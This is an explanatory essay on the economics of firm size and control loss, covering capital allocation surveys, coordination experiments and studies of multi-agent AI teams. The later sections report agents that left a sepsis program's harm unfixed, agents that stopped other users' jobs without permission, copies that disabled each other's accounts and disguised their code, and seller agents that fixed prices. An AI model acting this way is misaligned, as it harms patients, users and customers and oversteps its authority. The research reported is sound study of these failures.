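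Even here, private aims may not be the whole explanation. A chief executive may understand a proposal better when it comes from someone who speaks his language, or trust an old colleague more than he should. Goal-aligned unit managers would not pad their budgets, but a chief executive who found some of them easier to understand might still favour their units. The company's formal procedure would then serve a different purpose, making him compare the projects on the same terms.

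### Separating motives from knowledge

Suppose two conglomerates are each worth 10% less than their parts. In the first, the whole loss comes from internal lobbying. In the second, the managers are loyal but head office doesn't understand their businesses. A study of share prices would find the same 10% loss in both, but goal-aligned AI workers would recover all of it in the first firm and none in the second. Most large-sample studies can't separate these causes, because they measure the total cost of size or diversity, and every firm in them has employees with private aims.

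For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (2025), Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes sent a questionnaire to the finance chiefs of 992 diversified companies in Western Europe in 2010, asking about motives and knowledge separately. The table shows how many of the 115 who replied agreed with each statement about the managers of their own divisions.

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| They know more about their businesses than headquarters does | 71% |
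| They would feel more committed to attracting investors if their divisions were independent | 62% |
| They try to influence how headquarters allocates capital | 56% |
| They prefer running a large division with more capital to running a small one | 56% |
| They would act more like entrepreneurs if their divisions were independent | 43% |
| They would work harder if their divisions were independent | 11% |

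Only the first statement is about knowledge, and it drew the most agreement. A goal-aligned workforce would still have this knowledge gap unless its members shared what they knew. Finance chiefs were more likely to agree with the statement in companies with unrelated businesses (80%) than in companies with related ones (64%). This supports the suspicion that some of the misallocation in diverse firms comes from honest ignorance at head office.

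Few of the finance chiefs surveyed thought that division managers held back effort, which counts against explanations in which salaried managers simply work less than owners. Lobbying and the wish for a larger division were much more common. Where managers wanted large divisions, 68% of finance chiefs reported lobbying, compared with 40% elsewhere. If these answers are right, a firm would gain more from AI workers because they do not compete for budgets than because they work hard.

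Only 12% of the companies surveyed replied, and their finance chiefs may see selfishness in the divisions more readily than poor judgement at headquarters. They also reported how common each problem was but not how much it cost. A knowledge gap that affects nearly every company may cost little if headquarters leaves the decisions to people who know more.

Nearly all the companies kept the final decision on major investments at headquarters, but about 40% of investment spending didn't need headquarters' explicit approval. Companies whose finance chiefs saw serious conflicts of interest tended to limit each division's investment to the cash it earned. That rule stops a division from lobbying for other divisions' money, but it also stops a division with an excellent project and little cash from getting any of that money. A company that trusted its division managers' motives could drop the rule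 and delegate more.

### The limits have moved

Corporate assets in the United States have become much more concentrated in the largest firms since the 1930s. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) reconstructs the sizes of American corporations from tax statistics going back to 1918. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. Over the same period, the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%.

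Concentration rose mainly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mainly afterwards in services, retail and wholesale. It rose more in industries that used more technology and had higher fixed costs, which suggests that economies of scale contributed.

People were probably no less self-interested in 2018 than in 1931, so private aims alone can't easily explain why the limit on firm size moved so far. Technology and better management methods must have changed either the other costs of size or the cost of keeping private aims under control. Computer networks like Walmart's may have done both, because a head office that can see each shop's stock can also see when a shop manager is doing badly.

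The figures do not show the economy moving towards one big firm, since the largest 1% of a million corporations would still be 10,000 firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. Assets can also grow without more people to manage. Canbäck points out that from the 1960s onwards the value added by large American manufacturers kept pace with the rest of manufacturing, but that their employment declined after 1979. Most theories of the costs of size are about managing people, so a firm with more machines and fewer employees may not be a test of them.

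Technology can weaken central control as well as strengthen it. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2014) studied manufacturers in the United States and Europe in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. They found that plant managers had more freedom to decide where software gave them better information about their own operations, but that both managers and workers had less where the company had better internal networks. This is probably because easier access to information lets people solve problems themselves, while easier communication makes it simpler to ask the boss.

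The study found correlations, which may have arisen because firms that already trusted their plant managers bought them better software. If the technology did cause the pattern, the findings are consistent with both Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view that AI favours central control and Goldfarb's view that it can favour local managers.

Early data suggest that AI favoured large firms. *AI Adoption in America* (2024), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, used a 2018 government survey of 850,000 American firms. Fewer than 6% of the firms used any of the AI technologies covered by the survey, but most of the very large ones did. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and that this growth was concentrated among firms that were already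 large.

Large firms may have adopted AI first because they had more data and money, so the survey does not show that AI made them large. Babina and colleagues measured investment in AI by the number of employees with AI skills. The firms they studied had hired people to build software, and those people still had careers and budgets to protect. The growth of these firms is evidence that AI can make a large firm more productive, but they grew before any firm could replace its division managers with AI workers.

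## Laboratory experiments on groups with shared payoffs

In a laboratory, researchers can separate causes that are mixed together in company data. They can remove most of the conflict between participants by paying them so that the same outcome is best for everyone. Any problems that remain might also affect goal-aligned AI workers.

Most participants were university students, who usually played for an hour or two and earned a few tens of dollars at most. The results are therefore better evidence that problems can arise without selfishness than of how large those problems would be in a company.

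### The weakest link

Some teams can do only as well as their least diligent member, as when a report cannot go out until somebody finishes the last chapter. The first laboratory test of this situation came from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In their minimum-effort game, each player secretly chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars:

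0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 1.30, the most anyone can earn. A player who drops to 6 earns only 1.20, so nobody gains by shirking while the others work. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 0.70. But a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns 0.10.

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes experiments in which groups of 14 to 16 students played up to ten rounds without talking and learned the group's lowest effort after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but later choices fell towards the lowest effort. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing 1, the lowest level. In fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90% of the students reached 7, the highest level, within seven rounds.

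*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

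The students in the large groups understood the game. In some sessions, van Huyck and colleagues made effort free for a few rounds, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. By the fifth of these rounds, 96% chose it. When effort became costly again, 84% of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds.

### How much trust a shared goal requires

Doubt about the other players is enough to produce this result. Suppose each of them will choose either 7 or 1. A player who chooses 7 earns 1.30 if all the others do the same and 0.10 if any of them chooses 1. A player who chooses 1 earns 0.70 whatever the others do. So 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all the others choose it is more than one half. With one other player, this means being more than 50% sure that he will choose 7. With 15 others, the player has to be about 95.5% sure of each one, because 0.955¹⁵ is about one half.

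The other players are making the same calculation. A player may be certain that everybody wants the best outcome and still choose 1, because he suspects that one of the others doubts another player.

These students only partly shared a goal, because each paid for his own effort. A goal-aligned worker would count the whole group's earnings. In a group of 16, if the other 15 choose 7 and the worker chooses 1, the group earns 18.60 less than if the worker had also chosen 7. If someone else has already chosen 1, the group loses only 0.60 when the worker chooses 7 instead of 1. The worker should therefore choose 7 as long as there is more than a 1 in 32 chance that all the others will. The table shows how sure each kind of worker has to be that each colleague will choose 7.

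| Group size | Worker who counts only its own earnings | Worker who counts the group's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 16 | 95.5% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 95% |

A shared goal makes the collapse much less likely, but larger groups still need more trust to avoid it. Loyal workers would choose 1 if they expected their colleagues to do so, because any extra effort would be wasted.

AI workers may have better ways to remove the doubt. If each could read, before acting, the plans the others would actually carry out, all of them could safely choose 7. People can only tell each other what they intend, and Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can communicate. Identical copies given the same information could also expect to make the same choices. A firm that gave its copies different information would lose some of this advantage.

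Even workers who can read each other's plans can fail by accident. Suppose every worker aims for 7, but each has a 1% chance of failing and delivering 1. Aiming for 7 then pays better than aiming for 1 only in groups of up to 69 workers. In a larger group, somebody fails too often for the extra effort to be worthwhile. A firm with thousands of such workers should organise them so that one failure does not ruin everyone's work.

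Another experiment by the same researchers shows how much the organisation of the work matters. Each player's earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one or two players who held back could not drag down everyone's earnings. According to Crawford, effort in groups of nine did not collapse, but it did not rise to the best outcome either. Nearly all the groups settled at the median of their first round, whatever it was.

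### Growing a group slowly

Large organisations do coordinate successfully outside the laboratory. Weber thought this might be because they start small, and tested the idea with groups of 12. He used the minimum-effort game with every payoff reduced by 40 cents, so that each player earned $0.90 if all chose 7 and $0.30 if all chose 1.

In five sessions, all 12 students played from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students played alone for several rounds. The others then joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time, after seeing the lowest effort in every earlier round.

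The results in the nine sessions were mixed:

- Three groups kept a lowest effort of 7 all the way to 12 members.
- Two others held on at 5 and 3 for at least two rounds at full size.
- Three had already collapsed to 1 when the twelfth member joined.
- One was still at 4 at that point and collapsed soon afterwards.

No group that started large did as well as the best of these. But when Weber counted each session as a single observation, the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

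Newcomers had to know a group's history for coordination to last as the group grew. In three further sessions, newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing what the group had done. Coordination had collapsed in all three groups by the time they had eight members. In each group, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 the first time they played.

In a related experiment, Weber let a participant act as manager and decide how fast to add people. All four managers expanded too quickly, and the lowest effort in their groups fell. Two of them started again, added people more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

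A company that grows by acquisition often adds many people at once, and the history they share is another firm's, which is the opposite of what worked here. But mergers do not always end badly. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let groups merge and members leave, in a version of the game that rewarded larger groups. Large, efficient groups formed in most of their experimental communities. They grew around small groups whose members always chose the highest effort and did not panic at an occasional dip, and people who were doubtful at first eventually joined in.

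Twelve people are also very few compared with a company. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, studied a game based on a bank run, in which depositors do best if nobody withdraws early. When leaving money in was risky enough, groups of more than ten always settled on the worse outcome, and the behaviour of smaller groups did not predict this.

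A firm with AI workers should find it easy to show newcomers the history. A new worker could start with the complete record, or as a copy of a worker who had been there from the beginning. The firm might then grow much faster than a human one without losing its good habits.

Copying workers would reproduce their bad habits as exactly as their good ones. One of Weber's groups came to expect that the lowest effort would fall by 1 whenever somebody joined. Several members lowered their choices in advance, which made the expectation come true. If a firm copied workers who had learned such a rule, every copy would expect the others to follow it, and the firm would have to change all their expectations together.

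### Merging two private languages

People who trust each other completely may still not understand each other. Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), tested how much this matters when two groups merge. They gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, saw eight of the pictures in a certain order and had to describe them so that the other student, the employee, could pick them out in that order. Each earned $1 minus 1/300 of a dollar for every second they took, so both wanted to finish quickly.

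The pairs took 249 seconds on average in the first round and 48 seconds by round 20. One pair began by describing a picture's three people, their clothes, their hair and the charts on their computers. After several rounds, they just called it "PowerPoint". But each pair invented its own names, and other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

The researchers then merged two pairs. A manager from one pair described the pictures to two employees at the same time, one from each pair, and was paid the average of their earnings. The time jumped to 130 seconds, with an increase in all 11 sessions, and even the manager's old partner became slower. Groups that had three members from the beginning were as fast as pairs, so the extra listener did not cause the slowdown.

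| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First five rounds after it | 111 seconds |
| Next five rounds | 61 seconds |

The merged group needed only three people instead of four to solve two sets of pictures. Weber and Camerer calculate that if everyone earned the same wage, the merger would pay for itself once the group's time fell below 69 seconds. The merged groups were that fast from the sixth round. The loss was therefore temporary, although real companies have far more than 16 things to name.

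This is evidence for the theory of specialised codes. A new owner who practised selective intervention could have left the two pairs alone at about 50 seconds, if he had realised how much integration would slow them down.

Before the merger, participants saw both pairs' past times and predicted how long the merged group would take, and 77% of them were too optimistic. Their average forecast was 69 seconds, while the actual average was 86. Only the person left out of the merged group could earn money from an accurate forecast, so the others had little reason to forecast carefully. Still, if executives make the same mistake, even a well-intentioned head office will integrate its divisions too often.

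The participants also blamed each other, even though none of them had conflicting interests. On a scale from 1 to 9, employees whose pair had been taken over rated their former partner's skill at 6.7 and their new manager's at 4.8. Members of the acquiring pair rated the newcomer as less able than their original partner, though they acknowledged that the newcomer's task was harder. In a real company, such judgements might lead to dismissals that waste the time people have spent learning each other's language.

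AI workers could avoid most of the delay by exchanging a list of 16 pictures and their names, if they can write their conventions down. If a worker learned its conventions in training and cannot list them, the firm could instead replace the acquired worker with a copy of the manager's old partner. In the experiment, the firm would have lost nothing by doing this, because the acquired employee knew nothing else of value. In an acquisition like Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil, the firm would lose the expertise it had paid for.

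Sharing a goal would not have corrected the overconfident forecasts, but an AI head office could record how its earlier mergers turned out and adjust its predictions.

### Keeping the right to decide

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied problems that a shared goal might remove. They turned Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate, whose interests partly conflict, into a card game. Of 36 cards, one was best for the boss, another was best for the subordinate, and 33 were worthless. The remaining card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Both players could pay to raise their chance of learning where the good cards were. Before they did so, the boss could give the subordinate the right to choose a card, and the subordinate would then have more reason to search.

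In the version where the boss had the most reason to give the subordinate the right to choose, she earned 40 points from her own best card and 35 from his. She gave up little by letting him choose and gained from his extra effort. A boss who cared only about her expected earnings should always have delegated, but the bosses did so just 43% of the time. Those who delegated earned 26.6 points on average, compared with 18.4 for those who did not. Subordinates also earned more when the boss delegated.

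Pessimism about subordinates does not explain why bosses kept control. Fehr and colleagues asked bosses how much effort they expected from subordinates, and used the answers to work out what delegating would have paid. In 92% of the cases where a boss kept control, she would have earned more by delegating, based on her own expectations. Practice helped only partly. In a longer, 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, bosses still kept control in more than 40% of the last 25 rounds.

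The bosses seem to have disliked being overruled. A boss who had delegated might discover her own best card and then watch the subordinate choose a different one. Bosses who had this experience were less likely to delegate in the next round. When the researchers changed the rules so that this could not happen, delegation rose to 67%, compared with 41% in a similar game where it could. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people avoid delegating because they expect to regret it.

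Authority also affected how hard people searched. Those with the right to decide put in more effort than was profitable, while many of those without it put in none, even though the first few units of effort cost almost nothing.

The transfer of authority was binding in this experiment, so bosses could credibly promise not to interfere, which most owners in the formal models could not do. The bosses usually chose to keep their authority anyway. Reluctance to give up control may therefore limit delegation even in firms that can make such a promise credible.

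A goal-aligned AI in the boss's place would delegate the decision whenever that raised the firm's expected gain, unless it had learned the human reluctance to delegate from its training data. But if the boss were still a person, having goal-aligned AI workers would not change how that person felt about being overruled. The boss might keep decisions that the AI workers could make better, and the firm would lose part of the benefit of employing them.

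## Experiments with teams of AI agents

An agent in these experiments is a language model that can run programs, edit files and send messages without a person approving each step. Most teams consist of copies of one model that differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen. Researchers can write the same goal into every agent's instructions, whereas students in a laboratory share a goal only as far as their payments make them. The agents also have no salaries or careers, so they come closer to goal-aligned AI workers than any group of people does. They may still fall short, because a model can follow the wording of its instructions and miss their purpose.

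### A check that nobody ran

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

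Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 people brings the average cost to $1,445, but a budget of $1,000 pays for only 14 treatments, enough for half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money.

In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders could not message one another. All nine agents were copies of the same Claude model, made by Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

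Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. On average across the five models, single agents caught a share of cases 24 percentage points higher than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points.

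They then tried various changes to the team:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 32 points |

Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either.

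A shared goal alone would not make such a group efficient. Suppose a full test costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10. Nine agents all want to minimize the group's total cost, but they cannot see who is testing. The best rule they can all follow is for each to test with a probability of 25%. They then run 2.25 tests on average, and 7.5% of the time nobody tests. The tests and the expected loss together cost 3, compared with 1 if a single agent is assigned to test.

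This doesn't explain why some agents saw the harm and left it alone. They seem to have treated their own part of the program as the goal, so they were obedient but not goal-aligned. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assignment is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work can cause new problems. But a worker that cared about the patients would at least have told the manager. Control loss can therefore occur even when workers have no private aims.

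More capable models will not necessarily fix this. In another task, the agents built a program that recommended news articles, and had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap, and explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7. A firm could not have predicted either result by testing one agent alone. Combining a safety lead with a written specification was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, and human firms already use it.

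### One agent for everyone or one agent each

All nine agents on the sepsis team worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents with different principals (the people they act for) in four settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers needed to get fixes into a shared program before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients competed for places in a full clinic calendar, and in the fourth, groups of friends or travellers arranged a shared order or booking.

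Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could send messages to the other agents. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Corrections before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
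| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one agent for everyone honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

Larger teams did worse with the computing budget, partly because many agents never did anything. When the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%.

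The experiments changed the number of people each agent served but kept the models, jobs and resources the same, so the results are evidence about divided principals. No agent on a team had to compare one user's needs with another's. Similarly, each unit at Sears was responsible for its own profit, and nobody below head office had to consider the whole company.

However, the agent that served everyone differed from the others in information as well as goals, because it also read everyone's requests. One of the remedies helps to separate these two causes. When Paliskara and colleagues told every programmer's agent which corrections mattered most, Opus 5 teams did about as well as teams that also had a leader, which reached 97% of the best possible value. The single agent reached 92%, so the teams did better even though each of their agents still served its own user. In that setting, the agents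 had mainly lacked a common ranking, and they accepted one when they got it.

With the computing budget, adding a leader that had no jobs of its own also helped. When the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 users did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not. So the benefit of one authority requires somebody to decide whose job comes first, but does not require one agent to do all the work.

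Without such a decision, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission to get what they needed, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, though the users whose jobs were stopped overnight might not consider them a success.

Copies of the same model can sabotage one another when their orders conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

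Newer models were better at ending these fights. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. A truce also does not settle which language the program should use, and in many of the successful runs the agents asked a human to decide.

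Separate goals do not always lead to conflict. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk, they used the public listings to match one another's prices. Companies staffed by similar agents might therefore behave like one large seller towards their customers without merging.

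### Facts that never reach the decision

Anthropic used a test called a hidden profile to study groups whose members had the same goal but different information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed which option was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

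A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because their discussions concentrated on what everyone already knew. People make the same mistake in such experiments. In team theory, sharing information helps because everyone uses it correctly. Here the agents could easily say whatever they liked, but the decisive facts still didn't change the vote.

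This kind of failure seems to become less common as models improve, but some losses that look similar have other causes. In the shared orders and bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, somebody had told the agent that placed the order about the user's request in at least 94% of runs. But the message had reached that agent's working memory in time in only 47% to 67% of runs, because the agent often placed the order before reading its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 46% succeeded, compared with 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. A better model might learn to check its messages first, but a firm can already enforce that check in software.

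At the clinic, the teams needed a clearer statement of the clinic's priorities more than they needed better communication. Among the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book when facts arrived over several calls, the responsible agent knew everything relevant in 57% of cases. It tended to offer a later appointment to avoid moving a routine patient. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit and gave some other instructions about following through, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. The single agent had succeeded 84% of the time without those instructions.

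### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game together, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the company asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

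AI agents can overload any resource they share. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate in any other way, they checked it up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

Similarity would help identical copies in the minimum-effort game, but it hurts when workers should spread out. Similarity also does not guarantee cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

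*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a simple remedy in groups of nine copies of a model. The copies saw the same record and had to choose which resource to use. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups the instructions contained no number, in some all nine copies saw the same number, and in others each copy saw a different number.

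| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

The different numbers hardly changed how often the agents chose each resource overall. Sol agents asked for the most popular one 158 times out of 216 with different numbers, and 160 times with a common number. But the different numbers did change how the choices were distributed within each group. Suppose ten agents choose between two printers that can each handle five jobs. All ten jobs get done if five agents choose each printer, but only five get done if all ten agents choose the same one. Over many groups, each printer may receive half the requests in both cases.

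The remedy did nothing for a third model, Haiku, whose agents chose the same resource whatever their instructions contained.

Greater ability may not solve this problem by itself, because copies of a better model would still be alike. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. A firm can also create variety by giving its workers different information, roles or training, though they will then have less of a common language.

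### When extra agents help

According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a team of AI agents typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as one agent doing an equivalent task. The team uses the extra tokens to give several agents the same background, send messages, and summarise work for the next agent.

Early studies often found that this spending made results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 260 configurations of agents. Imas, Koh and Legg report in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) that extra agents in this study lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Agents that worked without coordination magnified early errors up to 17-fold. But teams helped when a task could be split into separate parts.

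Handovers can explain the difference. If ten steps must be done in order, ten agents finish no sooner than one, but they have to hand the work over nine times, and the losses at each handover compound as in Williamson's control-loss model. If the steps are independent, the agents don't have to hand anything over until the end and can finish in a tenth of the time.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, another 2025 paper, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, sorted failures into poor system design, "misalignment" between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Imas and colleagues give its failure rates as 41% to 87% of tasks. "Misalignment" here does not mean that the agents wanted different things. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, attributes it to agents misjudging what their colleagues need to know. Meiklejohn considers these failures the hardest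 to fix, since rewriting the agents' instructions does not help. The clinic results count against that as a general rule, because new instructions were enough there.

More recent experiments have found tasks on which communication helps greatly. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. The team members had identical instructions and no assigned roles. They recorded their findings, failures and scores in a shared folder, and each had to claim a different approach before starting. An agent could adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

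On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working alone. Matching the team would have taken 33 lone agents. In one game, all 64 agents that tried it alone failed, but teams of five completed it 65% of the time. The gains came from only a few games, because most of the 25 were too hard for this model however many copies worked on them.

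Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also spent 96 hours trying to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their program took up 1,957 bytes. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best by a single agent was 3,160.

Park and colleagues think teams need enough computing time and a clear measure of progress. When agents had little time, working alone was better, because teams spent much of it coordinating. A pair of agents that communicated did no better than two separate attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks where agents often cannot tell which of two partial solutions is better.

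Working together also changes what agents look for. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a shared forum. These agents, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. In the code assigned to the separate agents, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Most of the group's advantage came from its freedom to specialise and to search where flaws were easiest to find.

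### A thousand agents on one theorem

The largest successes have been in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but nobody had translated the whole argument into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes 11 days of work, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

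The agents' first attempts failed. They lost track of the project's state and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which others. Any agent could look up what still needed proof and start on it.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led the team, with the other 999 as helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and a program checked each proof they submitted.

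No human manager could supervise 999 people directly. The leading agent could supervise 999 helpers partly because the database showed who was doing what, and partly because no one had to take a helper's work on trust. The run doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the agents also used a newer model than the earlier team and began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. A shared machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, so each of the 1,000 needed its own.

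Automatic checking removes one of the main disadvantages of a large team. Suppose a project has 1,000 parts, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a single error makes the whole project fail. Without checks, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. With a checker that catches every error, the team has to redo about ten parts, which adds about 1% to the work.

Peer review also worked better in this setting than on the sepsis program. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. A reviewer can settle whether a mathematical statement is true without seeing the rest of the project, but it is much harder to tell from one part of a program whether the finished product will miss sick patients.

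A team can check that a result is correct without knowing whether it is useful. In November 2026, a public project put 117 agents to work on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. In about twenty hours, they produced 457 results that Lean accepted. Maier (2026) argues in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that these results do not show the question is any closer to an answer. The Fermat teams, by contrast, knew which results they needed because they had a known proof to follow.

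Large teams of agents may not always need a known method. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had not yet reviewed the paper.

Mathematics is therefore a favourable case, but other kinds of work share some of its advantages. A firm can test software, reconcile accounts and measure whether parcels arrive on time. It cannot check a new product or a ten-year investment in the same way, because customers decide later whether it succeeds. Even when a test is available, someone has to run it. The sepsis teams had 400 patient records with the correct answers, which any agent could have used to test the finished program. In the Fermat project, the software checked everything that agents submitted,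 so nobody had to decide who would do the checking.

### What better models may change

Some teams fail because their agents lack an ability that no form of organisation can supply. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of roles, and put others under a chief executive. The games were bad under every arrangement, with baffling controls and a pace that did not suit human players. Better models may well make better games, but training them to do so will be harder than training them in mathematics, because no program can reliably test whether a game is fun.

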